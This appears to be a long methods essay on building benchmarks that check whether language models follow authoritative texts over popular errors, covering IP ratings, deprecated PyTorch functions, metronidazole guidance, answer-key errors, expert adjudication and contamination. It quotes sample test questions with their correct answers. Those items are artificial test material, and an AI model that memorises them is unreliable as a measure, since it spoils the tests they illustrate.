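Manufacturers use the IP code from IEC 60529 to describe how well a casing keeps out solid objects and dust (the first digit) and water (the second). Samsung's *Solid foreign object and water resistance rating (IP ratings) guide* presents water resistance as a scale from 0 to 8. A reader could easily conclude that a device rated IP68 can withstand everything an IP66 device can.

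That reasoning works only up to 6. Ratings 5 and 6 are for water jets, while 7 and 8 are for immersion. According to the IEC's text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2009) adopted unchanged, a casing rated only 7 or 8 is "considered unsuitable for exposure to water jets" and need not meet the requirements for 5 or 6. A product that passes both kinds of test can carry two codes, such as IP66/IP68.

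> A camera's only IP marking is IP68. Under IEC 60529, does this marking mean that the camera meets the requirement for powerful water jets (second digit 6)?

The correct answer is no. The question asks about the marking because a particular camera might survive a jet anyway. The control could ask whether an IP66 marking covers splashing water (second digit 4). The answer is yes, because second-digit ratings up to 6 include the lower ones.

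A buyer who reads that one IP68 phone survives 30 minutes at 1.5 metres could also take those figures as the definition of IP68. Under the standard, the manufacturer and the user agree on the conditions for a second digit of 8, which only have to be more severe than those for a 7.

> Does IEC 60529 itself fix the water pressure and duration of the immersion test for second digit 8?

The correct answer is no. The control is the same question about second digit 7, and its answer is yes. A tester should count a product page as an error only if it presents one phone's depth rating as the meaning of IP68.

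Nobody seems to have counted how many pages get each of these items right or wrong, and the correct rule about water jets may be common. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, repeats the rule almost word for word. But its list of double codes gives IP65/IP68 twice and leaves out IP66/IP68. A slip like this probably appears on few other pages, unlike the mistaken belief about jets.

### Standards for sale

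One shop lists the IEC's 91-page 2001 version of IEC 60529 at €473.02 before tax. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association publishes the US edition and reserves all rights in it (NEMA, 2020). A model's training data may therefore include Samsung's guide and many similar pages, but not the standard. If the model then gets the question about jets wrong, the cause may be that the standard was missing from its training data, not that the popular claim appeared more often.

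A standard that is sold may still have been in a model's training data. A public-interest website has posted the whole Indian edition, citing the public's right to information. Its machine-readable text is poor in places. The double code IPX5/IPX7 appears as "IPX511PX7", and the table of double codes is scrambled, but the sentence about water jets is readable. A model could also have learned the rule from Schneider Electric's page. A tester can search an open training corpus for the water-jet sentence, or use it in a completion test like Calderon and colleagues'.

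RFCs make a natural comparison group because anyone can read them for free. Suppose a tester has two sets of items with similar support ratios, one based on RFCs and the other on standards that are only for sale. If models do equally badly on both, missing text is probably not the main cause. If they do badly only on the second set, giving them the text of the standards may be enough to fix the problem. The comparison is imperfect because RFCs are about software, which many web pages discuss, and many sites copy the RFCs themselves. The tester should therefore also match the sets on how often the correct rule appears.

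### Old code and deprecated functions

The closest measured evidence comes from programming. Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's maintainers deprecate a function, they advise against using it and may name a replacement, though the function usually keeps working for a while. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The library's documentation is the authoritative text here, and old code on the web takes the place of popular secondary sources.

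In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. Between 77 and 91 per cent of the completions used neither function, and the table covers the rest.

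| Deprecated function used (%) | In outdated code | In updated code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| CodeGen 6B | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 |

The first two columns reflect the same behaviour, despite their very different figures. When a model used one of the two functions, it mostly chose the one that the original programmer had used, 70 to 90 per cent of the time in outdated code and 82 to 91 per cent in updated code. The variables and other functions in the surrounding code differed between the two sets, which gave the models a clue. Continuing old code in the old style is a good prediction, and it may even be the right choice, since a project that runs on an old version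 of a library may not have the replacement function.

The overall rates are weak evidence of which functions models favour, because 32 per cent of the test code came from outdated functions. A model that always copied the programmer, and recognised both kinds of code equally well, would also have used deprecated functions 32 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues report that larger models generally used more deprecated functions, an apparent case of inverse scaling. In the CodeGen family, the overall rate rose by 9.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. About half of this rise occurred because outdated code made up a larger share of the completions counted. In updated code, the rate rose by only about two points, and not at all between the two larger models.

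The effect of frequency is also hard to isolate. The researchers found about twice as much updated code as outdated code overall. Deprecated functions made up 42 per cent of the examples for PyTorch and 45 per cent for scikit-learn, another machine-learning library. Yet the models used them at a rate of roughly 50 to 70 per cent for PyTorch and around or below 20 per cent for scikit-learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch is harder because it moved many functions to a new place without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gives few clues.

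Some changes may also have been missing from a model's training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, according to *APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024), and the 145 pairs include changes from library versions released up to 2024. Bai and colleagues reduced the influence of old code by writing their prompts from official documentation. The seven models they tested still recommended deprecated functions 28.78 per cent of the time, so surrounding code is not the only cause. This result doesn't show how much was due to frequency and how much to changes missing from the training data.

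### Tests on newer models

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, reused the 145 pairs with three small open models, including the newer Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. They started with code that used the replacement function, asked each model for five completions, and kept the code if at least one completion used the deprecated function. This left more than 2,000 examples per model for their main set, so the models still produce deprecated functions even where the original code had been updated. Because the examples were selected for these failures, their number can't be compared with the 9 to 18 per cent rate from 2024.

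In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of ignorance more directly by describing each change in the prompt. They used 270 changes from versions released after December 2023, later than most of their 11 models' training data. Given only a short description, the models at least partly adopted the change 74.64 per cent of the time on average. Of the failures, 16.4 per cent were uses of the old function and 42.1 per cent were omissions. Models can therefore keep using an old function after being told about the change, but this explained a minority of the failures. Only 45 of the changes were deprecations. Another 97 were new functions, which may have had no older version for the models to use instead.

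*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests the strongest models. It compares functions that stayed the same across versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy with functions that changed. The 13 models had to choose the right function for a given version or recall its parameters (the inputs it accepts). The table gives average scores for five of them.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
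|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |

Larger Qwen3.5 models did better on changed functions, so there was no inverse scaling, but the gap didn't close. In every family, the gap tended to be widest for the newest versions. Naming the version in the prompt made almost no difference, but describing what the function should do added 10 to 20 points. In a separate run, Sonnet 4.6 could search the web but never did in 16,444 PyTorch questions.

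The training data for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ended after the release of the newest version in the test, yet both still did worse on changed functions, so ignorance of recent releases doesn't fully explain the gap. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to programmers having written less code for newer versions. That would be an effect of frequency, but they did not count the code in any model's training data. Functions that have stayed the same for years are probably also better known.

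A preference for old functions does not explain most of the errors either. When models had to choose a function, at most 2.5 per cent of their answers named one that existed only in other versions. More often, they chose a different valid function or made one up. They confused versions more when listing parameters from memory, and about 4 to 14 per cent of those parameters belonged to another version.

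A disagreement item about code could separate these causes better. As with superseded medical guidance, it would need a change that happened well before the model's training data ended, and the tester would have to count how often each function appears. The question could then name the version and include no code:

> According to the documentation for PyTorch 1.9, which function should new code use to solve a least-squares problem, `torch.lstsq` or `torch.linalg.lstsq`?

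The correct answer is `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The tester could ask again with a few lines of old code above the question, and a third time with a few lines of new code. If the answer changes with the code, the model is at least partly following the context. If it gives `torch.lstsq` every time, the tester can check whether it can identify the replacement before attributing the error to the older function's popularity.

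## Who decides which answer is correct?

The mining procedure produces a list of questions, each with a proposed answer called the key. The key is wrong if the program extracted the claim incorrectly from the authoritative text. These errors can be rare among all the extracted claims but common in the finished test, because an incorrectly extracted claim usually looks like a disagreement between the sources.

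Suppose a program extracts 10,000 claims from specialist texts and misreads 2 per cent of them, or 200. Popular pages contradict 5 per cent of the other 9,800, or 490. The tester keeps only the claims that popular pages seem to contradict. These are the 490 real disagreements and up to 200 misreadings, since a page that states a rule correctly will contradict a misread version of it. The answer key would then be wrong for as many as 200 of the 690 items, or 29 per cent.

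If *m* is the share of claims misread and *d* is the share of the rest that popular pages contradict, the largest possible share of wrong keys is

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *d*)

The problem gets worse as real disagreements get rarer. If popular pages contradicted only 1 per cent of the correctly read claims, up to 67 per cent of the keys could be wrong. The true share would usually be lower than these limits, because popular pages never mention some of the misread rules.

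One sentence in *Metronidazole Tablets*, the FDA's 2021 label for a common antibiotic, tells patients to stop drinking alcohol "while taking Metronidazole tablets for at least three days afterward". An "and" is missing after "tablets", so a program might interpret the restriction as lasting only three days. Another section of the label makes clear that the restriction covers the whole treatment and at least three days after it.

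### How wrong keys can reverse a result

Suppose each of the 690 questions has two options, and a small model guesses on all of them. A large model correctly answers 60 per cent of the real disagreements and 95 per cent of the misread items, which are easier because popular pages get them right. On the misread items, the grader gives credit only for wrong answers.

| | Small model | Large model |
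|---|---|---|
| Credited on real disagreements (of 490) | 245 | 294 |
| Credited on misread items (of 200) | 100 | 10 |
| Score with the wrong keys | 50% | 44% |
| Score with corrected keys | 50% | 70% |

The large model is better on both kinds of item but gets the lower score, so the tester would report inverse scaling. The large model would have to get 68 per cent of the real disagreements right to match the score of a model that guesses.

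Wrong keys of this kind make the popularity hypothesis look stronger than it is. On every misread item, the popular answer is correct, but the grader records it as a popular error. The better a model knows the field, the more often this happens.

### Wrong keys in an expert benchmark

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, went through a similar filter. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. They tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained for human review.

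A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. For example, if each attempt were a separate question and 3 per cent of them, or 2,100, had wrong keys that no model matched, those questions would make up 16 per cent of the 13,000 that survived.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated the questions and suggested improvements, but they did not have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds programs for searching scientific literature, later used experts and its own software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found published evidence that directly conflicted with 29 per cent of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. (This figure is unrelated to the 29 per cent in the earlier example.) The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent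 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

HLE's developers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers. The figure would have been 25 per cent if they had flagged every question on which a single reviewer dissented. Neither audit strictly measured how many of the benchmark's answers were wrong, because a dissenting expert can be mistaken and published papers can conflict with a correct answer. The results still suggest that expert authors and a quick expert review are not enough to ensure that the answers are correct.

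One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, and the contributor cited chapter 797 of the US Pharmacopeia, a standard for preparing sterile drugs. FutureHouse's reviewers and an independent expert thought the chapter's one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, and that staff should use an opened ampoule immediately. They suspected the one-hour answer came from a slide in a presentation on the website of California's pharmacy regulator. If so, the official answer repeated a secondary source's misstatement of the standard, and a model that had learned the standard itself would have been marked wrong.

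*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since systematically revised the benchmark. Revising a test after its release helps later users but makes their scores hard to compare with earlier ones. A tester should therefore settle the answer keys for disagreement items before running any models.

### An adjudication procedure

Adjudication, in which experts decide which answer counts as correct, is expensive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) note in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that medical, legal and scientific consultants commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour and ten minutes per answer, two experts would cost about $69,000 for the 690 candidates in the example, compared with $1 million for all 10,000 claims. Checking only the candidates is therefore a sensible compromise, although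 the matched control items need checking too.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the jurisdiction, date and edition in the question, with an expert's help.
2. Rank the field's sources before looking at the candidate items, and record which kinds of question each source can settle.
3. Give two experts the question and the relevant texts, but not the mined key or the popular answer. Each expert answers separately and quotes the passage that supports the answer.
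4. Measure how often the experts agree, before they discuss anything.
5. Send disputes to a third expert, who answers without seeing the first two answers and then compares all the quoted passages.
6. Discard the items that remain disputed, and publish how many there were and why.

A tester who ranks the sources only after seeing the test items can always find some official text that contradicts the popular pages. That would produce plenty of items on which the sources disagree, but many of them would depend on the tester's choice of source.

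The experts work without the answer key because a plausible explanation can persuade a reviewer who would have reached a different answer alone. They need the texts because they may otherwise rely on what they learned years ago. One doctor replied "med school" when Norman and colleagues pressed him to name the sources for his answers.

Norman and colleagues used software to score answers to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses, some from experts and some from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In medicine, the doctor scored 0 for factual references and the model scored 1.78. The software also rated the doctor's answers as more likely overall to be hallucinations. Doctors don't usually cite sources when they talk to patients, so the scores partly reflected a professional habit, and experts answering such questions need instructions on citing. The researchers had written the medical questions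 before bringing in the doctor to answer them, and they concluded that experts should be involved from the start.

Their study also suggests avoiding questions that have no definite answer, because adjudicators can't turn them into disagreement items by voting. For example, the law gives a single answer to who can register to vote in Arizona, but whether joint pain and swollen fingers mean psoriatic arthritis often can't be settled until the patient has had tests.

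### Measuring agreement

Two experts can agree often by chance, especially if most of the answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each expert chooses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In these two invented cases, the experts agree on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

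| | Each answers no to 50 questions | Each answers no to 90 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Two people who each answered no nine times out of ten without reading the questions would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. This matters for disagreement items because the correct answer to a question based on a popular error is often no. Mixing in control items whose answer is yes makes kappa more informative and stops the experts from guessing that every answer is no.

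Kappa doesn't measure whether the experts are right. If both learned the same folk rule during their training, they may agree in rejecting a correct key, and the tester would then discard the kind of item the test needs. When both experts reject the mined key, someone should therefore compare the passages they quoted with the one the program extracted. If the program misread the text, the corrected question may still be useful as a control item.

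Discarding disputed items may also leave the test with too few rules that have complicated exceptions, because these are likely to cause more disputes than simple rules. The tester should publish the discarded items by field and by cause of disagreement, so that readers can see what the test leaves out.

### Metronidazole and alcohol

The advice about drinking while taking metronidazole is a hard case for this procedure because two US authorities contradict each other. The Contraindications section of the 2024 FDA-approved label for Flagyl 375, a branded metronidazole capsule, instructs patients to stop drinking "during and for at least three days after therapy". The stated reason is a reaction similar to the one caused by disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence that makes people ill if they drink.

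The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), however, states in the bacterial vaginosis section of its *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* that refraining from alcohol while taking metronidazole "is unnecessary". The section cites a review that found no convincing evidence of the reaction. The earlier warning came from laboratory experiments and from individual cases in which alcohol alone or the drug's ordinary side effects could equally well have caused the symptoms. Metronidazole also doesn't block the enzyme that disulfiram blocks.

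Ryder (2021), in *High-level Review*, described the CDC's change of position as somewhat controversial, given what doctors are taught. A 2026 review, *Ethanol as a Modifier of Drug Toxicity in Humans*, calls the evidence for an interaction between metronidazole and alcohol weak and still debated. It describes a double-blind study in which healthy men taking metronidazole drank alcohol and showed no such reaction.

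The metronidazole label is newer than the CDC's 2021 guidelines, but the CDC still presented those guidelines as current in 2026, so neither text is simply out of date. If a tester asked whether people can drink alcohol while taking the drug, a pharmacist relying on the label might say no, and a doctor relying on the guidelines might say yes. A third expert could not settle the dispute by finding that one of them had misread a passage, so the tester would have to discard the question.

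The details also vary by edition and country. Under the August 2010 FDA-approved label for Flagyl, patients had to wait only one day after treatment before drinking, and the Contraindications section did not mention alcohol. The protocol for a British trial, *Metronidazole versus lactic acid for treating bacterial vaginosis (VITA)*, sets the period at 48 hours, citing the drug's official product summary. In Canada, trichomoniasis guidance from the British Columbia Centre for Disease Control states that alcohol is not contraindicated with metronidazole.

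Ranking the FDA above the CDC, or the reverse, would produce a single answer but hide the conflict. It makes more sense to let each text settle questions about itself:

> According to the 2024 FDA-approved label for Flagyl 375 capsules, should patients stop drinking alcohol during treatment?

> According to the CDC's 2021 treatment guidelines for sexually transmitted infections, do patients need to refrain from alcohol while taking metronidazole?

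The answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. Two experts with the texts in front of them should easily agree on both.

Popular sources seem to follow the label. For example, the Mayo Clinic's page on metronidazole repeats the instruction to avoid alcohol during treatment and for at least three days afterwards. Nobody seems to have counted how many popular pages do the same, but if most do, the question about the CDC is a disagreement item and the question about the label is a control. A model that answers both correctly has at least associated each position with the right organisation.

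The tester should take the answer key from the guidelines themselves. Relias Media's *CDC Updates Trichomoniasis Treatment Guidelines*, a report for health professionals, gives the new advice on alcohol as no more than one drink a day, but the CDC's passage sets no such limit.

### What a document states and what is true

A drug label can supply the answer key for a question about the label's instructions to patients, because a model can report those instructions without endorsing them. The label is the wrong source for a question about whether drinking alcohol with the drug is dangerous. A model that weighed the evidence and concluded that the interaction probably doesn't exist would lose a mark despite reasoning well, and the test would reward deference to authority.

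In law and engineering, the two kinds of question often have the same answer. Copyright registration is voluntary in the United States because the statute makes it so, and the IEC's standard defines what a casing's IP68 rating means. In medicine, the FDA can decide what a drug's label must contain but not how the drug interacts with alcohol in the body. A medical text can settle what is recommended, but questions about a drug's effects depend on evidence that may change.

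How a tester words an item depends partly on whether the correct answer is disputed. A question about US copyright need not name the statute, as long as it names the country and the date. Leaving the statute out is closer to how people ask, and it avoids prompting the model to recall an official text. A medical item based on disputed guidance has to name the document, which makes it a somewhat different test. A model might give the popular answer to an ordinary question about alcohol but the correct one when the question mentions the CDC. The tester should report results for the two kinds of item separately.

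The objection also limits what a score means. A high score on questions about documents shows that a model knows what the documents state, not that it is truthful in general. Measures of trusted source alignment, which count agreement with trusted publishers, have the same limit. Models trained to score well on such questions might also learn to repeat official advice when the evidence is against it. A good answer to an ordinary question about metronidazole would explain the conflict between the label and the guidelines, but a yes-or-no item cannot reward that explanation.

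### DrugAudit and its ranking of sources

In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that ranks sources in advance. DrugAudit has 3,772 questions based on eight drug databases, including FDA labels. They retrieved records from the databases and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a question for each, with exactly that record as the answer. They then scored seven systems on their answers and the sources they cited.

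The researchers gave each type of source a weight. Regulators' records and peer-reviewed sources, such as FDA labels and PubMed, counted 1.0. Curated databases, such as DrugBank, counted 0.7, and sites the researchers classed as secondary aggregators counted 0.5. An answer that cited one FDA label and one aggregator would score 0.75 for its sources.

These weights mostly reflect how close a source is to the original record rather than how reliable its claims are. FAERS, the FDA's collection of reports about suspected side effects, has a weight of 1.0, although a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. LiverTox, a reference work that assesses evidence on liver damage from drugs, has a weight of 0.5. The weights also wouldn't settle the metronidazole question, because the label has a weight of 1.0 and a PubMed citation of the CDC's guidelines presumably would too.

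The choice of rules can change the results considerably. DrugAudit accepts a citation of the original source when the answer key names a database that draws on it. DrugClaw scored 0.42 to 0.43 for matching the right source under this rule, up from about 0.20 under an older rule that required matching names. The change is reasonable, and the researchers report that changing the weights did not affect the overall ranking. But they designed both the rules and DrugClaw, the winning system, so it would help to have outsiders approve the ranking method before any system is tested.

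No pharmacist checked the full set of answer keys in DrugAudit. Wang and colleagues considered this unnecessary because a program had copied the answers from the databases, but they proposed that clinicians review the 383 questions that draw on several sources as a next step. A language model audited the items and passed 95.2 per cent. The base-rate problem is smaller here than in a disagreement test, because the researchers didn't select questions that popular pages seemed to contradict. If a tester selected only those questions from DrugAudit, any wrong keys would make up a larger share of the items.

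### Why two model judges can share an error

Two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers in DrugAudit as correct, partly correct or wrong. They agreed on 94.0 per cent of 22,471 pairs of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.88. These figures exclude 15 per cent of the 26,404 pairs attempted, because at least one verdict in each was unreadable. About half of each judge's verdicts on the version of DrugClaw that gives longer answers were unreadable, so the agreement figure covers the clearer cases.

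The results also show why kappa is useful. The judges agreed on 95.9 per cent of the answers from a system called ToolUniverse, the highest rate for any of the seven systems, but kappa was only 0.815, the second lowest. ToolUniverse declined to answer 88 per cent of the questions, so most of the verdicts were probably the same and the judges would often have agreed by chance.

A kappa of 0.88 shows that the judges applied the key in much the same way. It doesn't show that the key was right, because both judges graded each answer against it. If the key repeated a popular error, two careful judges would both give credit for the error and mark the correct answer wrong.

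Replacing the answer key with model judges would not solve the problem. Suppose a tester asks two models to settle 100 disagreement items from memory, and both have learned the popular error on the same 30. They could agree on all 100, with a kappa of 1, and still get 30 wrong. A third model trained on similar web text might make the same 30 mistakes. Comparing the judges' answers would reveal errors that differ between them, but not the shared errors that disagreement items are meant to test for.

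Wang and colleagues chose judges from model families that none of the tested systems used. This prevents a judge from favouring its own family's answers, but models from different families can still learn the same error from the same web pages. In Jha's comparison of crowd-workers and experts, the model judges agreed more often with the crowd, which suggests that this risk is real.

Model judges are still useful for less demanding work, such as checking whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They can also check a key against a supplied passage, although a popular error they have memorised might affect how they read it. To estimate how many errors the judges share, a tester can take a random sample of the items they agree on and have experts answer those questions without seeing the keys. Sampling only the disputed items would miss every shared error. If the experts find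 no wrong keys among 300 agreed items, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the keys for agreed items are wrong, provided the experts don't make the same errors.

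## How can leaked answers be kept from spoiling the test?

Once experts have settled the answer key, the tester has to keep it away from the models. Most benchmark designers would prefer a model to have seen nothing close to their questions, but a disagreement test works only if the model was trained on the authoritative text. If a model never saw section 408 of the copyright statute in training, its answers can't show whether it follows the statute over forum posts.

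### What a model may have read

If a model correctly answers that mailing yourself a song adds no legal protection, it may have learned this from the statute or the Copyright Office's page. Learning from these sources is legitimate, and the test depends on it.

The model may also have been trained on articles debunking the envelope myth. These aren't leaked answers either, but enough of them would make the myth the minority view in the training data and spoil the test item.

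Strictly, contamination means that the training data contained the test question with its answer. A model may then answer correctly only because it memorized that answer. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more of the facts they read, so they probably store more leaked answers too. In a scaling test, their scores would then rise with size, and the tester would mistake this for support for the correctness hypothesis.

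Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, often by looking for documents that share a string of text with them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists several such methods, including one used for GPT-4 that looks for a match of 50 characters. If the published answer key to a disagreement test quotes a long sentence from a statute, a filter like this might delete the statute itself, and the model would lose the text that the test requires. A published key should therefore cite the section by number instead of quoting it.

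### How publishing an item can spoil it

Publishing a disagreement item reveals an error that most popular pages make, and people may start to correct it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 pages assert an error and 20 deny it, for a support ratio of 75 per cent. The tester publishes the item, a journalist writes about rules that chatbots get wrong, and 50 sites repeat the correction. The support ratio falls to 60 of 130 pages, or 46 per cent. A model trained on the new pages could then get the item right by following the majority.

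Test items about obscure errors are the easiest to spoil, because fewer new pages are needed to offset the ones that repeat the error. By Jia and colleagues' counts of the Dolma corpus, about 160 more debunking pages would eliminate the majority in favor of magnet therapy for arthritis, compared with roughly 1,800 for the claim that fluoride causes cancer.

Nobody seems to have measured how often publishing a test has this effect. Before testing each new generation of models, a tester can check for it by repeating the page count on web pages collected near the models' training cutoff. If most pages on an item no longer contain its error, the item can become a control.

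### Private questions and marker strings

The simplest defence is to keep the questions private. *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article by Guha, Zhang and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, cites the example of NIST's face recognition tests, which began in 1994. Companies submit their systems and NIST runs them on private data, so the companies have little chance to tailor a system to the test.

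A tester usually sends the questions for a commercial language model to the developer's computers, where they may be logged. The tester then has to rely on the developer's promise not to train on them, or run the model on hardware that the developer doesn't control.

The tester can put the same meaningless string of characters, called a canary string, in every file of the test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model later reproduces the string, it has probably trained on a copy of the test.

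*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same 28-character string in its public repository and on every private item. Its detection procedure looks first for exact copies of the string, then for copies with a few characters changed or missing. If a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the repository, the private items have probably leaked. But it is hard to rule out that a developer had a copy of a public repository. A separate string for the private items would make the source of a leak clearer.

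Marker strings also work only if everyone who copies the test keeps them. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 study from Scale AI by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, found copies of HLE and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) from which other people had removed the string. A model can also learn an answer without learning to reproduce the string, so its failure to reproduce the string doesn't prove that the answers haven't leaked.

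Reworded copies are even harder to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that posed the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in another coding test. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates. With a disagreement item, it may be unclear what a filter should remove, because a reworded question with its answer key looks much like an ordinary help page that gives the right answer.

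### Rewording the questions

A tester might reword leaked questions so that a model can't recognise them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this, from swapping synonyms to translating the questions into Chinese. They chose five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and ten models that showed no sign of having seen them, then trained the models on the questions.

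The researchers scored each rewording method on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewording. Resistance is the share of reworded questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals. Overall accuracy can hide low fidelity. A model that gets the first two of five questions right before the rewording and the last two right afterwards scores 40 per cent both times, even though the reworded questions measure something different.

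No method was significantly more resistant across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both measures. Rewording has an extra weakness when the answer is a fact, because a model that learned the fact from a leaked key can give it however the question is phrased. For example, it could still answer that buying shares back through an IRA destroys the tax loss. Rewording can also change the law that applies. Replacing "published" with "performed" in a question about copyright registration would change when the three-month grace period starts.

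### A 19.8-point drop in law and ethics

Some researchers use rewording to detect contamination instead of preventing it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a study of six models, Reddy M and Karmakar (March 2026) had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One version was a plain paraphrase, and the other referred to things by a property or an event instead of by name. To give an invented example, a question about *Miranda* might mention the case that led police to warn suspects before questioning them.

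Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent on the originals, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions. The researchers also broke down the results for the indirect versions by subject:

| Subject | Original (%) | Indirect (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5 | 43.7 | 19.8 |
| Ethics | 61.5 | 41.6 | 19.8 |
| Computer science | 67.7 | 54.1 | 13.5 |
| Biology | 79.2 | 70.8 | 8.3 |
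| Mathematics | 41.6 | 36.5 | 5.1 |
| History | 82.3 | 80.2 | 2.1 |

Reddy M and Karmakar read the drops in law and ethics as evidence that the models had relied on familiar wording from contaminated questions. The drops do suggest that success depended partly on how the question was phrased, but they don't show that the models had trained on the questions, because an indirect reference also makes a question harder. The model has to work out which case the question refers to before it can apply the rule, and a law student who had never seen the original could also fail at that step.

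To separate the effect of contamination from the effect of rewording itself, the researchers would have needed to reword some questions that the models couldn't have seen. If scores on those had also fallen by 20 points, contamination would explain none of the drop, and if they had fallen by 15, it might explain the other five. The researchers also don't report having experts check that GPT-4o's versions kept the same correct answers, and rewording is particularly likely to change the answer to a legal question.

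The size of the drops is uncertain too. Each subject had about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points is between three and four questions per model. Averaging the subject figures gives 66.0 per cent on the originals instead of 61.5, and a drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Because the subjects had roughly equal numbers of questions, the two averages should nearly match, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

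The proposed link with contamination is weak as well. In a separate experiment, the researchers searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8 per cent as contaminated because the search results contained the answer and much of the question. Philosophy had the highest rate, at six questions out of nine. But the law and ethics questions in the rewording test came from other MMLU subjects, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, and neither is among the 15 most contaminated subjects the researchers list.

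In a third experiment, the researchers hid a word of the question, or one of the wrong options, and asked the models to fill it in. The models restored enough to be flagged on 72.5 per cent of questions. This is more direct evidence of memorisation, although a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The researchers compared the results with random guessing but did not repeat the experiment on new questions.

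A small drop in score on reworded questions wouldn't rule out leaked answers, since a model can still use leaked facts when the wording changes. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Unpublished siblings

A better check is to compare a model's scores on published questions with its scores on new, unpublished questions of the same kind from the same document. If the model does much better on the published ones, their publication may be the reason.

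The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally hard. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, carefully checked this when they wrote new questions to match TruthfulQA's questions on misconceptions. Neither people nor a model trained for the task could reliably pick out the new questions. Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets, though the margin of error for two of them was more than seven points. The researchers then tested 20 newer models, some of which scored as much as 16 points higher on the published questions. They attribute the gap to "direct or indirect exposure", which could include articles that discuss the published misconceptions as well as leaked answer keys.

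A tester starting from scratch can avoid most of this work by writing all the items first and choosing at random which to publish. The published and unpublished sets should then differ only by chance in difficulty and in support ratio. Randomising whole rules is safer than randomising single questions, because an article correcting one published item may well explain the neighbouring exception too.

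In this invented example, the tester has also run an older model, trained before the items came out:

| Accuracy | Published items | Unpublished siblings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Older model | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

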